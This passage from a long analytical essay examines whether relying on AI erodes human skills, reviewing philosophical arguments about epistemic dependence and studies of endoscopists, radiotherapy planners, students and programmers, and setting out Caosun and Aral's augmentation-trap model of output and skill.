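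The owner has a problem even if the agent never fails. An owner who can't read the books can't tell a good year from an accounting error, and is in a weak position when the contract comes up for renewal. If the agent costs £20,000 a year and going back to human accountants would cost £90,000, the supplier can charge nearly £90,000 before the owner has a financial reason to leave. A rival agent that could take over the records would bring the price down. An owner who wants to depend on AI but not on one supplier should insist on records that another system can read.

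### Why it can be rational to depend

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig defended reliance on experts, arguing that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself". He believed that smoking causes cancer, although he didn't have the evidence himself and would have needed years of training to assess it. He argued that his belief was still rational because he had good reason to think that medical researchers had good reasons for it. He thought someone who insisted on settling the question alone would probably end up with a cruder and less reliable view.

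Experts also depend on knowledge they haven't checked themselves, as Hardwig showed with a physics paper that had 99 authors. None of them could have done the experiment alone, and many wouldn't have known how a given number in the paper was obtained. If people could know only what they had checked for themselves, nobody would know the result of that experiment.

If an AI detects cancer better than doctors do, and good studies show it, then deferring to it is rational for the same reason that deferring to a doctor is. The doctor's own skill may fade, but patients go to doctors to get well. This is a serious challenge to the view that dependence on AI is bad in itself. An Atlantic essay quoted in The Week's *‘Deskilling’* calls AI-assisted cancer detection "plainly beneficial" even if individual clinicians become slightly less sharp.

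The ordinary division of labour supports the same conclusion. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) points out that people already rely on pilots, translators, judges and farmers. They gain from this because skills take time to practise, and relying on others leaves them more time for their own. A surgeon who also kept up her baking, plumbing and accountancy in case she needed them would be a worse surgeon. Anyone who argues that a skill is worth keeping therefore has to say what people should give up to practise it.

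Andy Clark and David Chalmers went further in *The Extended Mind* (1998), arguing that a tool can be part of its user's mind. They imagined a man called Otto who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to go to the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address. A woman called Inga remembers it. Clark and Chalmers said that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so the address counts as one of his beliefs even before he looks it up. The notebook qualifies because Otto always has it with him, can consult it easily and trusts what it says. (They also considered requiring that he had consciously accepted the information at some earlier point.)

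On this view, testing Otto without his notebook to find his true ability is as odd as testing Inga with part of her brain switched off. Clark applied the idea to current AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025). He argued that humans have always built thinking systems out of brains and outside resources, and that fears about AI repeat Plato's fear that writing would ruin memory. He cited evidence that human Go players began to play more original moves after programs surpassed them. But he thought people would have to get much better at judging what to trust and when.

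Unlike Otto's notebook, whose entries he wrote himself, a chatbot gives its users answers they have never seen before, let alone accepted. Its workings are also hidden, as Cardiff University's *Digital Technology and Cognitive Scaffolding* (2025) observes of search engines. Users are therefore unlikely to learn to do without it the way Krakauer's abacus experts learn to do without beads.

Depending on a chatbot can be risky even if the chatbot counts as part of the user's mind. Clark and Chalmers accepted that if a person's mind extends into their surroundings, interfering with those surroundings could be as wrong as interfering with the person. Stealing Otto's notebook would be something like injuring his brain. By the same reasoning, a company that retires an AI model would be removing part of its customers' minds, so those customers would have more reason to care about who controls the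 model.

### Control, shared errors and checking

Otto owns his notebook, but a few companies own the leading AI models and can change, reprice or withdraw them, and governments can order them to. A patient who loses faith in one doctor can find another, whose licence doesn't depend on the first doctor's employer. AI users also have some choice, and a firm has more with models it can download and run on its own computers. These models remove the risk that a supplier will cut the firm off, but they don't help an owner who can't tell whether the output is right.

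Dependence on a shared tool can also make a group's judgement worse while improving each member's, because everyone then makes the same mistakes. Suppose two doctors each miss a certain cancer in 10% of cases. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss it in only 1% of cases (0.1 × 0.1). If both instead defer to the same AI, which misses it in 5% of cases, each doctor misses half as many cancers, but a patient who sees both is five times as likely to go undiagnosed. Real doctors' mistakes overlap, since they read the same textbooks, so two unaided doctors would both miss the cancer in somewhere between 1% and 10% of cases.

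Hardwig's argument also depends on somebody being able to check the expert. The layperson needs good reason to think that the expert has good reasons, and usually gets it from other people who understand the subject, such as the examiners who licensed the doctor and the colleagues who would notice if she were incompetent. A patient can rely on an AI in the same way if competent people have tested it on cases where they know the right answer. Most people can therefore depend on AI, as long as some can still judge its answers without it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns of a future in which people can still delegate a task but can't accurately judge the outcome.

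Some outputs are easy to check without the skill that produced them. Anyone can see whether a satnav has led them to the right street, and the wholesaler's owner can compare the cash figure in the accounts with the bank balance. But it may take the owner a year to find out whether the agent correctly predicted that a customer would pay, and by then it will have made hundreds of similar predictions.

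### When delegation is harmless

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe being in control as the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, which takes enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in the way. They say delegation can be harmless as long as the delegate is "reliable" and people need the skill it replaces only in "limited contexts of importance". Few people can now light a fire by rubbing sticks together, but because people can buy matches, they are better at lighting fires than their ancestors were. Chin and colleagues don't object to people losing skills to AI as long as they develop new ones that, together with the AI, let them deal with more than they could before.

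Calculators easily pass this test, and so does satellite navigation for most drivers. It is doubtful whether the accounts agent passes, because the owner needs some understanding of the books to make every important decision about the business.

Judging what counts as "limited" under this criterion means weighing how rarely a skill is needed against the harm of not having it. An airline pilot may need to land without automation only once in a career, but hundreds of lives may depend on it. If a firm needs a skill once in twenty years on average and would lose £1 million without it, keeping the skill is worth up to £50,000 a year (£1 million ÷ 20), ignoring interest. That might pay for a part-time accountant, but not a whole department.

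"Reliable" also has two meanings, being right and being available. An agent that makes almost no mistakes but shuts down when its supplier loses a lawsuit is reliable only in the first sense. A service can also look reliable to each customer while exposing all of them to the same failure. If 10,000 firms lose their accounts agent in the same week, they will all try to hire the same accountants, and the £1 million estimate will be too low.

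### Moral skill and the influence of surroundings

Under Chin and colleagues' criterion, a skill is valuable for what it helps people achieve. The philosopher Shannon Vallor is concerned with skills that are part of being a good person. In *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015), she argued that people develop moral judgement as they would a craft, through repeated practice in real situations. A nurse learns how to comfort a frightened patient by doing it, often badly at first. If a care robot does the comforting, the patient may be content, but the nurse won't learn. Vallor called this moral deskilling, and had similar worries about soldiers and autonomous weapons. She thought technology could also improve moral skills if people designed and used it with that in mind.

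*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) suggests that people who pay attention to their own character and judgement may gain humane skills in exchange for technical ones, though it acknowledges that there is no sure way to bring this about. Moral skill is much harder to measure than accuracy in reading mammograms, so Vallor's argument rests mainly on an account of how people learn, with little direct measurement.

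Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, thinks that telling people to use more willpower, as Vallor's argument could be taken to do, asks too much of them. She separates skills such as basket-weaving or coding, whose loss may do no harm, from the core human capacities to know, create, form relationships and persevere. People develop these capacities slowly, with the help of mentors and among others who value them. Their surroundings also influence what they do, as when a library encourages reading or a phone encourages swiping. Ferdman calls surroundings that hinder this development "capacity-hostile environments", and holds that society has a duty to provide better ones.

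The Korean diaries give her some support. Several participants felt they had no real choice about using language models. One graduate student's professor had told him to use them to get paperwork over with. Others had come to feel that asking a person for help was an imposition, although some who had to ask found people more helpful than the AI. When participants worked without AI, they understood their work better and felt it was more their own, but they went back to offices and laboratories that expected the faster pace of work with AI.

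Ferdman's line between skills and capacities is hard to draw in practice. Many people think by writing, so a person who stops writing may lose more than a way of producing documents. The same may be true of programmers who stop writing code. Her argument also rests on the view that a good life consists partly in exercising human capacities well, which someone happy to spend the saved time on leisure may not accept. But her point about surroundings doesn't depend on that view. If a firm sets its deadlines on the assumption that everyone uses AI, an employee who wants to keep a skill has to practise it in the evenings. The wholesaler's owner ended up unable to read the accounts through a series of sensible decisions about what to pay for, without ever choosing that outcome.

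## What happens to people's ability when AI is taken away

Experiments can show, at least in part, whether AI use weakens people's own abilities. Researchers let people use AI, take it away, and compare their unaided performance with their performance before they had AI (U0) or with that of similar people who never had it (an estimate of C1). The results so far are mixed, partly because unaided performance can fall for several reasons, some of which take years to have an effect and others only minutes.

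### How AI use could weaken a skill

The most familiar cause of skill loss is disuse, as with the accountants who forgot routine tasks. Disuse usually takes months or years to erode a skill. A person may also lose one part of a skill while still doing the job every day. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which doctors' eyes travelled less across the screen when a program marked suspicious spots in the bowel. Doctors who use such a program still carry out the whole examination, but they may get less practice at searching.

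When a chatbot gives learners the answer, they can also miss practice they would have learned from. This can harm them even if they lose none of the skills they already have.

People may also give up sooner. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, suggest two reasons. First, AI finishes tasks in seconds, which changes people's sense of how long a task should take. Working alone then feels like more effort than before, and each use of AI makes the next more tempting. Second, people who never struggle through a problem on their own don't find out what they are capable of. A drop in persistence can appear within minutes and might disappear just as fast. It lowers test scores even when the skill is intact, because people skip questions they could have answered.

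Finally, people may misjudge what they can do without AI. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) reports a board-game experiment in which players with an AI assistant finished with an average of 27 discs out of 64, against 22 for players without one. Once the assistant was gone, they had no reliable advantage, but they rated their own success higher than the other players rated theirs. The better someone had done with the assistant, the worse they tended to do alone (a correlation of −0.31). *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found that people's scores on logic puzzles with AI gave too high an estimate of how well they would do afterwards without it. Misjudgement could reduce skill indirectly, because people who believe they can still do a task have little reason to practise it.

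### Doctors who already had the skill

Colonoscopy is the best-studied case of experienced professionals using AI. The doctor, an endoscopist, passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. AI systems analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

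Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that had introduced AI. They compared 795 colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with 648 done without it in the three months after. The share in which the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Sánchez gives a 95% confidence interval for the drop of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance is an unlikely explanation, though the true drop could be small. The drop remained after statistical adjustment for other factors. If six points is right, the doctors were missing an adenoma in about one in five of the patients in whom they would previously have found one.

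The study has a U0 and a U1 but no C1, because no similar group of doctors went without AI over the same months. Sánchez names seasonal variation, longer-term trends and a change in the mix of patients as possible causes of the drop. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) collects further objections from the published debate. The patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect how many adenomas there are to find. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't report how long the doctors took to withdraw the camera, which is when they inspect the bowel wall, so the doctors may have been hurrying. Neither the number of adenomas per examination nor the detection of advanced growths fell significantly.

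That last objection is weaker than it sounds, at least for advanced growths. They are rarer than ordinary adenomas, so a study of this size could easily miss a real fall in their detection. Another objection is that doctors would be unlikely to depend on this type of AI, because an earlier randomised trial found no benefit from it. But other trials did find a benefit, and doctors may pay less attention when a program is also checking for growths, whether or not it helps.

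Pedersen and colleagues ran a trial in Norway in which 13 endoscopists did 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a measure that doesn't require laboratory analysis.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
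| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, found more polyps with the AI. Their detection rate afterwards was still higher than at the start, but that difference almost disappeared once Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for changes in the patients. The experienced doctors didn't gain from the AI and didn't get significantly worse after it. Of the thirteen, six did worse after AI than before, five did better and two stayed about the same, which is roughly what we would expect if AI had no lasting effect.

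Pedersen and colleagues think the timing of the tests may explain why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when they did the unaided examinations. They may have got used to waiting for the AI's box to appear, a habit that could wear off once the AI is permanently removed. A study by Okumura and colleagues counts against this explanation, because it also looked at unaided examinations after AI was introduced and found no decline over three years. But Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors may improve over that long for other reasons, which could hide a loss.

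The Polish and Norwegian results may also be more similar than they look. Both can be expressed as odds ratios, where a value below 1 means that detection became less likely. The ratio is 0.69 (confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89) for the Polish study and 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12) for the experienced Norwegian doctors. A true value of 0.8 would be consistent with both, and would lower a detection rate of 28% to about 24%. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm, so it would miss a decline in detecting those.

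The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. About 17 months passed, on average, between their first and last phases, and they might have been expected to improve in that time anyway, so the lack of change could mean they learned less than they otherwise would have. But Pedersen and colleagues cite research in which trainees' detection rates levelled off after their first 300 colonoscopies, which leaves less room for improvement. Three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, so the trial could easily have missed a modest change in either direction.

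### "My intuition is rusting"

Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year following 42 people who worked in cancer care at a North American hospital system. The hospitals had begun using a commercial AI system to draft radiation treatment plans, which must deliver enough radiation to the tumour while sparing the organs around it. Planning became 15% faster and the plans got slightly better. After some months, however, a senior doctor said, "My intuition is rusting." He used to sense immediately when something was wrong with a complicated plan, but this now happened less often.

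The researchers also observed 52 work sessions over the year. One dosimetrist, a specialist who works out the details of the plan, would normally have made three or four candidate plans by hand, but now often stopped at one or two after seeing the AI's version. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. When the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan from scratch during a workshop, they managed it but took longer than they used to.

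This is good evidence that people were practising less, because the researchers saw it happen. The evidence that they had lost ability is much weaker, consisting only of self-reports and one informal exercise with a couple of people and no comparison group. Many of the staff had also seen AI as a threat to their jobs from the start, which may have made them quicker to notice signs of decline. Still, some of what they described would be hard to detect in any other way, and a hospital that measured only the speed and quality of finished plans would have seen nothing wrong.

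The decline probably didn't affect everyone equally. One senior doctor ignored the AI's plan in complex cases, and so kept practising where judgement mattered most. Some less experienced colleagues trusted the system even in complex cases. Ehsan and colleagues think the risk is greatest for people who had not fully learned manual planning before the AI was introduced, which is closer to never-skilling than to deskilling.

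### Fifteen minutes with a chatbot

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,222 people in the United States for three randomised experiments. In the first, 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, starting with easy ones such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some, chosen at random, had the chatbot GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. It already had the solutions, so they only needed to type "answer?" to get one. The researchers then removed the chatbot without warning. On the last three problems, people who had used it got 57% right, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone. They also skipped 20% of these problems, compared with 11% for those who had worked alone.

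A flaw in the design probably exaggerated this gap. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, because they might not know how to do fractions. But people in the AI group could pass this test by asking the chatbot. The exclusions removed 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, so more of the people who were weak at math stayed in the AI group.

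The second experiment, with 667 people, fixed the problem by giving everyone a short test without AI at the start. The gap shrank to six points, with those who had used AI getting 71% right and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. The third experiment tested 201 people on reading comprehension. After AI was taken away, those who had used it got 76% right, against 89% for the control group, and skipped 8% of the questions, against 1%. The effect therefore isn't confined to arithmetic, but the second experiment's six-point gap is a better guide to its size in arithmetic than the first experiment's 17-point gap.

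In the second experiment, the decline was concentrated among people who used AI to get answers. They made up 61% of the AI group and later solved 65% of the problems. The 27% who had mostly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the control group. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so this difference doesn't establish that asking for hints protects people's skills. The remaining 12% said they hadn't used it at all, and they solved 89%. The control group also worked without AI but solved far fewer, so these people were probably more able or more motivated than average. The same may be true, to a lesser extent, of the people who asked for hints. All these groups had done about equally well on the initial test, but that test was easy and may not have revealed differences between them.

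Fifteen minutes is too short a time to forget how to subtract fractions, so the gap probably comes partly from missed practice. The control group had just tried 11 problems on their own, whereas many people in the AI group had tried few or none. Lower persistence may explain some of the rest. Participants' pay didn't depend on getting answers right, so people who had just lost a convenient tool may not have bothered to continue. A student in an exam or an engineer with a broken system would have a reason to keep trying.

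Liu and colleagues warn that such effects could build up over months or years of daily use. Their experiments can't test this, because participants used AI only briefly and took the final test immediately afterwards. The effect might instead fade after a short break.

### Learning something new with AI

The evidence of harm is stronger for people who are still learning. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) describes a randomised experiment in which roughly 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chatbot, with a version set up as a guided tutor, or without AI. Practice scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot than without AI, and 127% higher with the tutor. In a later exam without AI, students who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had practised without AI, according to *Faster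 Completion, Less Learning* (2026).

This result measures the learning students missed, so those with the chatbot may still have learned some mathematics. The guided tutor largely removed this harm, according to *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026). But students who used the tutor did no better on the exam than those who practised without AI, even though their practice scores had more than doubled.

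*Faster Completion, Less Learning* looks for the same effect outside an experiment, in millions of interactions on a commercial mathematics platform during the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release. It uses differences in how easily problems can be handed to a chatbot and in whether students are supervised. It concludes that generative AI reduced both the time students spent on problems and the knowledge they built. Nobody assigned these students to use AI or not, so other differences between problems and students could explain part of the pattern. But the study covers a far longer period than any of the experiments.

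*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested 52 programmers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, an unfamiliar Python library that helps a program do several things at once. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that would write complete solutions on request. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. Anthropic sells AI coding tools, so it had no commercial reason to want this result.

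The AI group saved little time, averaging about 23 minutes against 25 for the control group, a difference that could easily be chance. Some people in the AI group spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. PPC Land's *AI coding tools could be stealing tomorrow's expertise while boosting today's productivity* reports that only about 20% of the AI group left all the coding to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the control group learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them without help.

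Shen and Tamkin also went through the screen recordings and found six ways in which people had used the assistant.

| Use of the AI assistant | Average time (minutes) | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then worked to understand the code | 24 | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 24 | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts | 22 | 65% |
| Handed over the coding | 19.5 | 39% |
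| Relied on it more and more as the session went on | 22 | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it find or fix errors | 31 | 24% |

Surprisingly, the programmers in the highest-scoring group let the AI write the code before they had tried it themselves. If this result is reliable, people can learn from a ready answer if they then work to understand it. But only about 26 people had the assistant, so each group's average comes from a handful of them. The programmers also chose their own approach, so those who kept asking the AI to fix errors, who were both the slowest and the lowest-scoring, may have been struggling from the start.

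The assistant in this experiment was GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024. Programmers who use current agents would probably finish much faster than the control group, but they might see less of the code. The experiment can't show how much they would learn, but its finding about errors suggests they might miss chances to learn from errors, since an agent that tests and repairs its own code leaves them few.

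AI can also let people do work far outside their training while learning little from it. Shen and Tamkin describe research by Wiles and colleagues in which consultants without a technical background used AI for data-science tasks. Wiles and colleagues called the AI an "exoskeleton" because the consultants' extra technical ability did not last once they lost access to it. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (not the Wu who wrote *AIDA*), people wrote better Facebook posts, performance reviews and welcoming emails with AI, but did not keep the improvement in later tasks they did alone.

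The consultants had little skill to lose. They missed a chance to learn only if they would otherwise have learned to do the work themselves, for example by taking a statistics course, rather than passing it to a colleague.

### People who did no worse without AI

The best evidence that people can keep what they gain from AI comes from Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's study of customer support agents. The agents kept up their faster pace when the AI assistant went down. These outages were a fairly good test because the agents didn't choose when they happened and couldn't save easy customers for them.

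The agents may have learned because they still had to judge whether each suggestion was suitable and carry on the conversation themselves. Customers also tend to ask the same questions, so a novice could soon learn a good answer to most of them. Skills that people need mainly for unusual cases may not improve in the same way. The data from the outages cover only the agents' pace after a short interruption, so they don't show how well the agents would have worked after a month without the assistant.

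Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, found no harm in a randomised experiment with 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant received an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem, studied several sources and wrote a reply that diagnosed the problem and proposed a solution. Some had an assistant based on GPT-4.1. AI raised scores by 1.24 standard deviations among people with less education and by 0.83 among people with more education.

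Immediately after the task, everyone answered questions about it without AI, which included explaining the root cause of the problem. People who had used AI did no worse than those who hadn't. The less educated group did slightly better, by 0.17 standard deviations. So using AI for a task doesn't always leave people knowing less than if they had done it alone.

However, the follow-up questions were about the same business problem, so someone who had just read the AI's diagnosis could repeat it without having become any better at diagnosing problems. Control participants who had failed to find the cause had no correct diagnosis to repeat. Cruces and colleagues accept this limit and say that their results show short-run carry-over, not lasting skill. Liu and colleagues gave people new problems to solve, which is a harder and more useful test of ability.

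How people used the AI seems to have mattered in Argentina too. Participants who got a lot of help from it did equally well on the main task whether they spent a long or a short time on the task. In the follow-up, those who had spent longer scored 0.73 standard deviations above a comparison group that had used little AI and spent little time, while those who had worked quickly scored only 0.07 above it. The similar results across the programming, fractions and Argentine experiments are suggestive, but people chose how much effort to make in all three, and more conscientious people may just do better on tests.

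Other experiments have found neither a gain nor a loss. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* reports that in one by Karny and colleagues (2024), people did better with AI but showed no detectable decline or learning afterwards. The same paper describes a less reassuring study that lasted several weeks. Participants' accuracy at the start of each session, before they had used AI, did not detectably improve over that time, and their accuracy on new questions just after using AI got worse from week to week.

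### Brain recordings and surveys

Some of the best-known evidence for harm comes from *Your brain on ChatGPT*, a study of essay writing by Kosmyna and colleagues (2025). Its 54 participants wrote essays in three 20-minute sessions over four months, using a language model, a search engine or neither. The researchers recorded brain activity with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG). According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), people who used the language model showed weaker connectivity between brain signals and were worse at quoting from the essays they had just written.

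Weaker connectivity during an easier task isn't evidence of a weaker brain, just as a cyclist's slower heartbeat on an electric bike isn't evidence that the bike has damaged the heart. The poor recall is more informative, since it suggests that people hadn't taken in what they submitted, but people who can't remember an AI's sentences may still be able to write their own.

To find out whether writing ability had fallen, the researchers needed to take the AI away and compare its users with people who had never used it. Only 18 volunteers returned for a session in which they switched conditions, and only some of them went from using AI to writing alone. With so few people, one or two unusual writers could change the result. Jolakoski and colleagues conclude that the study doesn't establish permanent damage.

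Surveys can include far more people, but a survey that questions everyone only once can't show whether AI use caused a difference in ability. Gerlich (2025), a survey of this kind, found that people who used AI more often tended to score lower on critical thinking. AI use may have caused this, or people who dislike hard thinking may be more inclined to use AI. In another survey, by Lee and colleagues (2025), office workers reported putting less mental effort into tasks when they used generative AI. Saving effort is one of the main reasons to use it, so this finding is weak evidence about what they could do without it.

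People are also poor judges of their own ability. The board-game players overrated themselves after using AI, so a survey of them would not have shown that they had no reliable advantage left. Someone who has read a great deal about AI and skill loss may make the opposite error and blame AI for an ordinary bad day.

### The durations that remain untested

Reviews of the wider research haven't found proof of lasting harm. *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon, 2026) covers 565 empirical papers on digital technology in general and 22 more on AI. It deliberately includes only harmful effects, so it can't show whether the good outweighs the bad. Even so, it describes the erosion of higher-level thinking by generative AI as a hypothesis. All the AI studies tested people on a single occasion, although two also included parts that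 lasted for weeks, and they relied on self-reports even more than the older research did.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* reports that meta-analyses of earlier technologies mostly contradict the fear that such tools weaken people's minds. This gives some reason to doubt that AI will do so, but a limited one, because those technologies left most of the reasoning to their users. Harm from AI also remains unproven partly because there are few long studies. Almost all of the research so far would miss a decline that took five years to appear.

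Studies have mostly measured people's unaided ability over short periods. Liu and colleagues tested people after about 15 minutes, and Shen and Tamkin after about half an hour. Budzyń and colleagues covered the first three months after AI arrived. The Norwegian trial ran from 2021 to 2025, but each doctor used AI for only part of that time. However, Barcaui (2025), cited by Liu and colleagues, found in a randomised trial that undergraduates who had used AI for coursework still did worse some time later. Ehsan and colleagues' study lasted a year but barely measured unaided performance. The closest evidence for much longer periods comes from older automation, such as the accountants' software or the autopilots that leave airline pilots little manual flying to do.

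No study has followed professionals through several years of daily AI use while regularly testing them without it and comparing them with similar colleagues who never had it. Such a study would be hard to start now because so many professionals already use AI. Researchers could instead take AI away from a randomly chosen group of them for a few months. This would show whether their skills recover, but not how much better they might have become if they had never used it.

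Researchers also know little about how quickly a lost skill comes back. The Norwegian doctors' results suggest that any loss in finding larger polyps was either small or short-lived, but the trial didn't track their performance from day to day after the AI was removed. A hospital could plan for doctors to need a week of practice to recover, but a year would be a much more serious problem because patients would keep arriving.

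## Why output can rise while skill falls

Most experiments on AI and skill last minutes or months, but the effects of an employer adopting AI last for years. Mathematical models can show which assumptions lead to which outcomes over those years, though they can't predict what will happen. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) models a worker whose output jumps when AI arrives and whose skill then slowly declines. In this model, an employer who foresees the decline may still decide that AI is worth adopting.

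### Two equations

Usage, u, is the share of the work that a worker hands to AI, from 0 to 1. Skill, S, is what she would produce without AI, so it is the same thing as her unaided performance. Her output is

p = (1 − u)S + (α + βS − γu)u

The first term is what she produces on the work she keeps, and the second is what she and the AI produce on the rest. Alpha (α) is the productivity the AI supplies regardless of who uses it. Beta (β) is the part that scales with the user's skill, for example because an expert asks better questions and catches more mistakes. Gamma (γ) stands for diminishing returns, meaning that each extra piece of work she hands over gains her less than the one before.

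Her skill changes over time according to

dS/dt = κ[S̄(1 − u) − S]

Here S̄ is the skill she would have with full practice. In the equation, her skill moves towards the level her remaining practice can support. If she permanently hands over a quarter of her work, she ends up with three-quarters of full skill. Kappa (κ) is the speed of both forgetting and relearning. At 0.3 a year, skill covers half the distance to its new level in about 2.3 years.

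Whoever decides how much to use AI also has a discount rate, δ. If δ is 0.1 per year, they value output a year from now about 10% less than output today.

### An analyst and a clerk

Two hypothetical workers, an analyst and a clerk, both have β and γ equal to 1, κ at 0.3, δ at 0.1 and full skill at 1. Without AI, each would produce 1 a year. They differ only in α, which is 1 for the analyst and 2 for the clerk, whose AI does more of the job by itself.

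When β is 1, output is S + αu − u², so a small increase in usage immediately raises output at a rate of α − 2u. It also eventually lowers skill by one point for each point of usage. Because that loss arrives gradually and the decision-maker discounts it, it counts for only κ/(κ + δ), or 0.3/0.4 = 0.75. The best level of usage is where the gain equals the discounted loss, α − 2u = 0.75, so it is 12.5% for the analyst and 62.5% for the clerk.

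| | Analyst (α = 1) | Clerk (α = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | 12.5% | 62.5% |
| Output when AI arrives | 1.109 | 1.859 |
| Output in the long run | 0.984 | 1.234 |
| Skill in the long run | 0.875 | 0.375 |
| Long-run withdrawal loss | 0.109 | 0.859 |
| Total discounted output (10 without AI) | 10.16 | 13.91 |

With AI, the analyst ends up slightly less productive than she was before, which Caosun and Aral call steady-state loss. She can know this on the first day and still choose to use AI, because her output stays above 1, its level before AI, for nearly seven years. She gives later years less weight, so the early gains outweigh the small permanent shortfall that follows, and her discounted total is 10.16 instead of 10. If she cared about every future year as much as this one, the lost skill would count in full and she wouldn't use AI.

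The clerk is 23% more productive than before, but without AI he can do little more than a third of the work he once could. Losing the AI would reduce his output by nearly eight times as much as it would reduce the analyst's. The clerk's AI deployment is much better than the analyst's by the usual business measures, even though only the clerk ends up dependent on AI.

With these settings, nobody uses an AI whose α is below 0.75. Between 0.75 and 1.25, the worker ends up less productive than before, like the analyst. Above 1.25, the long-run effect on output is positive, and from 2.75 the AI does all the work and the worker's skill falls to zero. An employer can't easily tell the analyst's case from a good investment, because output jumps at first in both. Caosun and Aral suggest entry-level financial analysis with AI-written drafts as an example of steady-state loss, and experienced doctors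 using diagnostic AI as an example of lasting improvement, but nobody has measured α or β for either job.

### The augmentation trap

So far the analyst has chosen how much to use AI, and by her own reckoning she can't end up worse off, because she could have chosen not to use it at all. The augmentation trap begins when someone else sets her level of use. Caosun and Aral define the trap as AI use that leaves the worker with lower lifetime welfare than if AI had never arrived, calculated with the worker's own discount rate.

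Suppose the analyst's manager expects to stay in the job for about three years and so has a discount rate of 0.33. The lost skill now counts for 0.3/0.63, or about 0.48, instead of 0.75, and the manager sets usage at 26%. Output starts at 1.19, falls below its old level after about four and a half years, by which time the manager has probably moved on, and settles at 0.93. Discounted at the analyst's own rate, her output over her career totals 9.97, just under the 10 she would have had without AI.

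This meets the definition of a trap, but the loss is very small. The loss grows with the manager's impatience. A manager who cared only about today would set usage at 50%, and the analyst's total would drop to 8.75.

The trap also appears if the worker values her skill for reasons that the firm ignores. She may need it for her next job or her own projects, or she may like to understand things. Caosun and Aral add a term ωS to her welfare, where ω (omega) is how much she values each unit of skill apart from its use in this job. If the firm has the same discount rate as the analyst but leaves this term out, it still sets usage at 12.5%, and she is worse off than without AI once ω exceeds one-sixth. For the clerk, the threshold is five-sixths. The trap can therefore appear even when the productivity gain is large and lasting, but only if the worker cares about the skill nearly as much as the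 firm does.

In the model, warning people about skill loss wouldn't prevent it, because everyone already knows about it. Workers, as well as managers, can be impatient. Caosun and Aral point out that a worker whose promotion depends on this quarter's output may let her own skills decline.

Their measure has a weakness because it counts everything the worker produces as a benefit to her. An analyst on a fixed salary gets little of the early boost, but she takes her weakened skill to her next employer. For her, the trap could be deeper than the figure of 9.97 indicates. If instead her salary never changes and she stays until she retires, the firm bears most of the loss.

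### How experienced and new workers diverge

When β is above 1, skill makes AI more useful, so experts use it more than novices do. Overuse corrects itself, because an expert who relies on AI too heavily loses some skill, gets less out of the AI and goes back to doing more of the work themselves.

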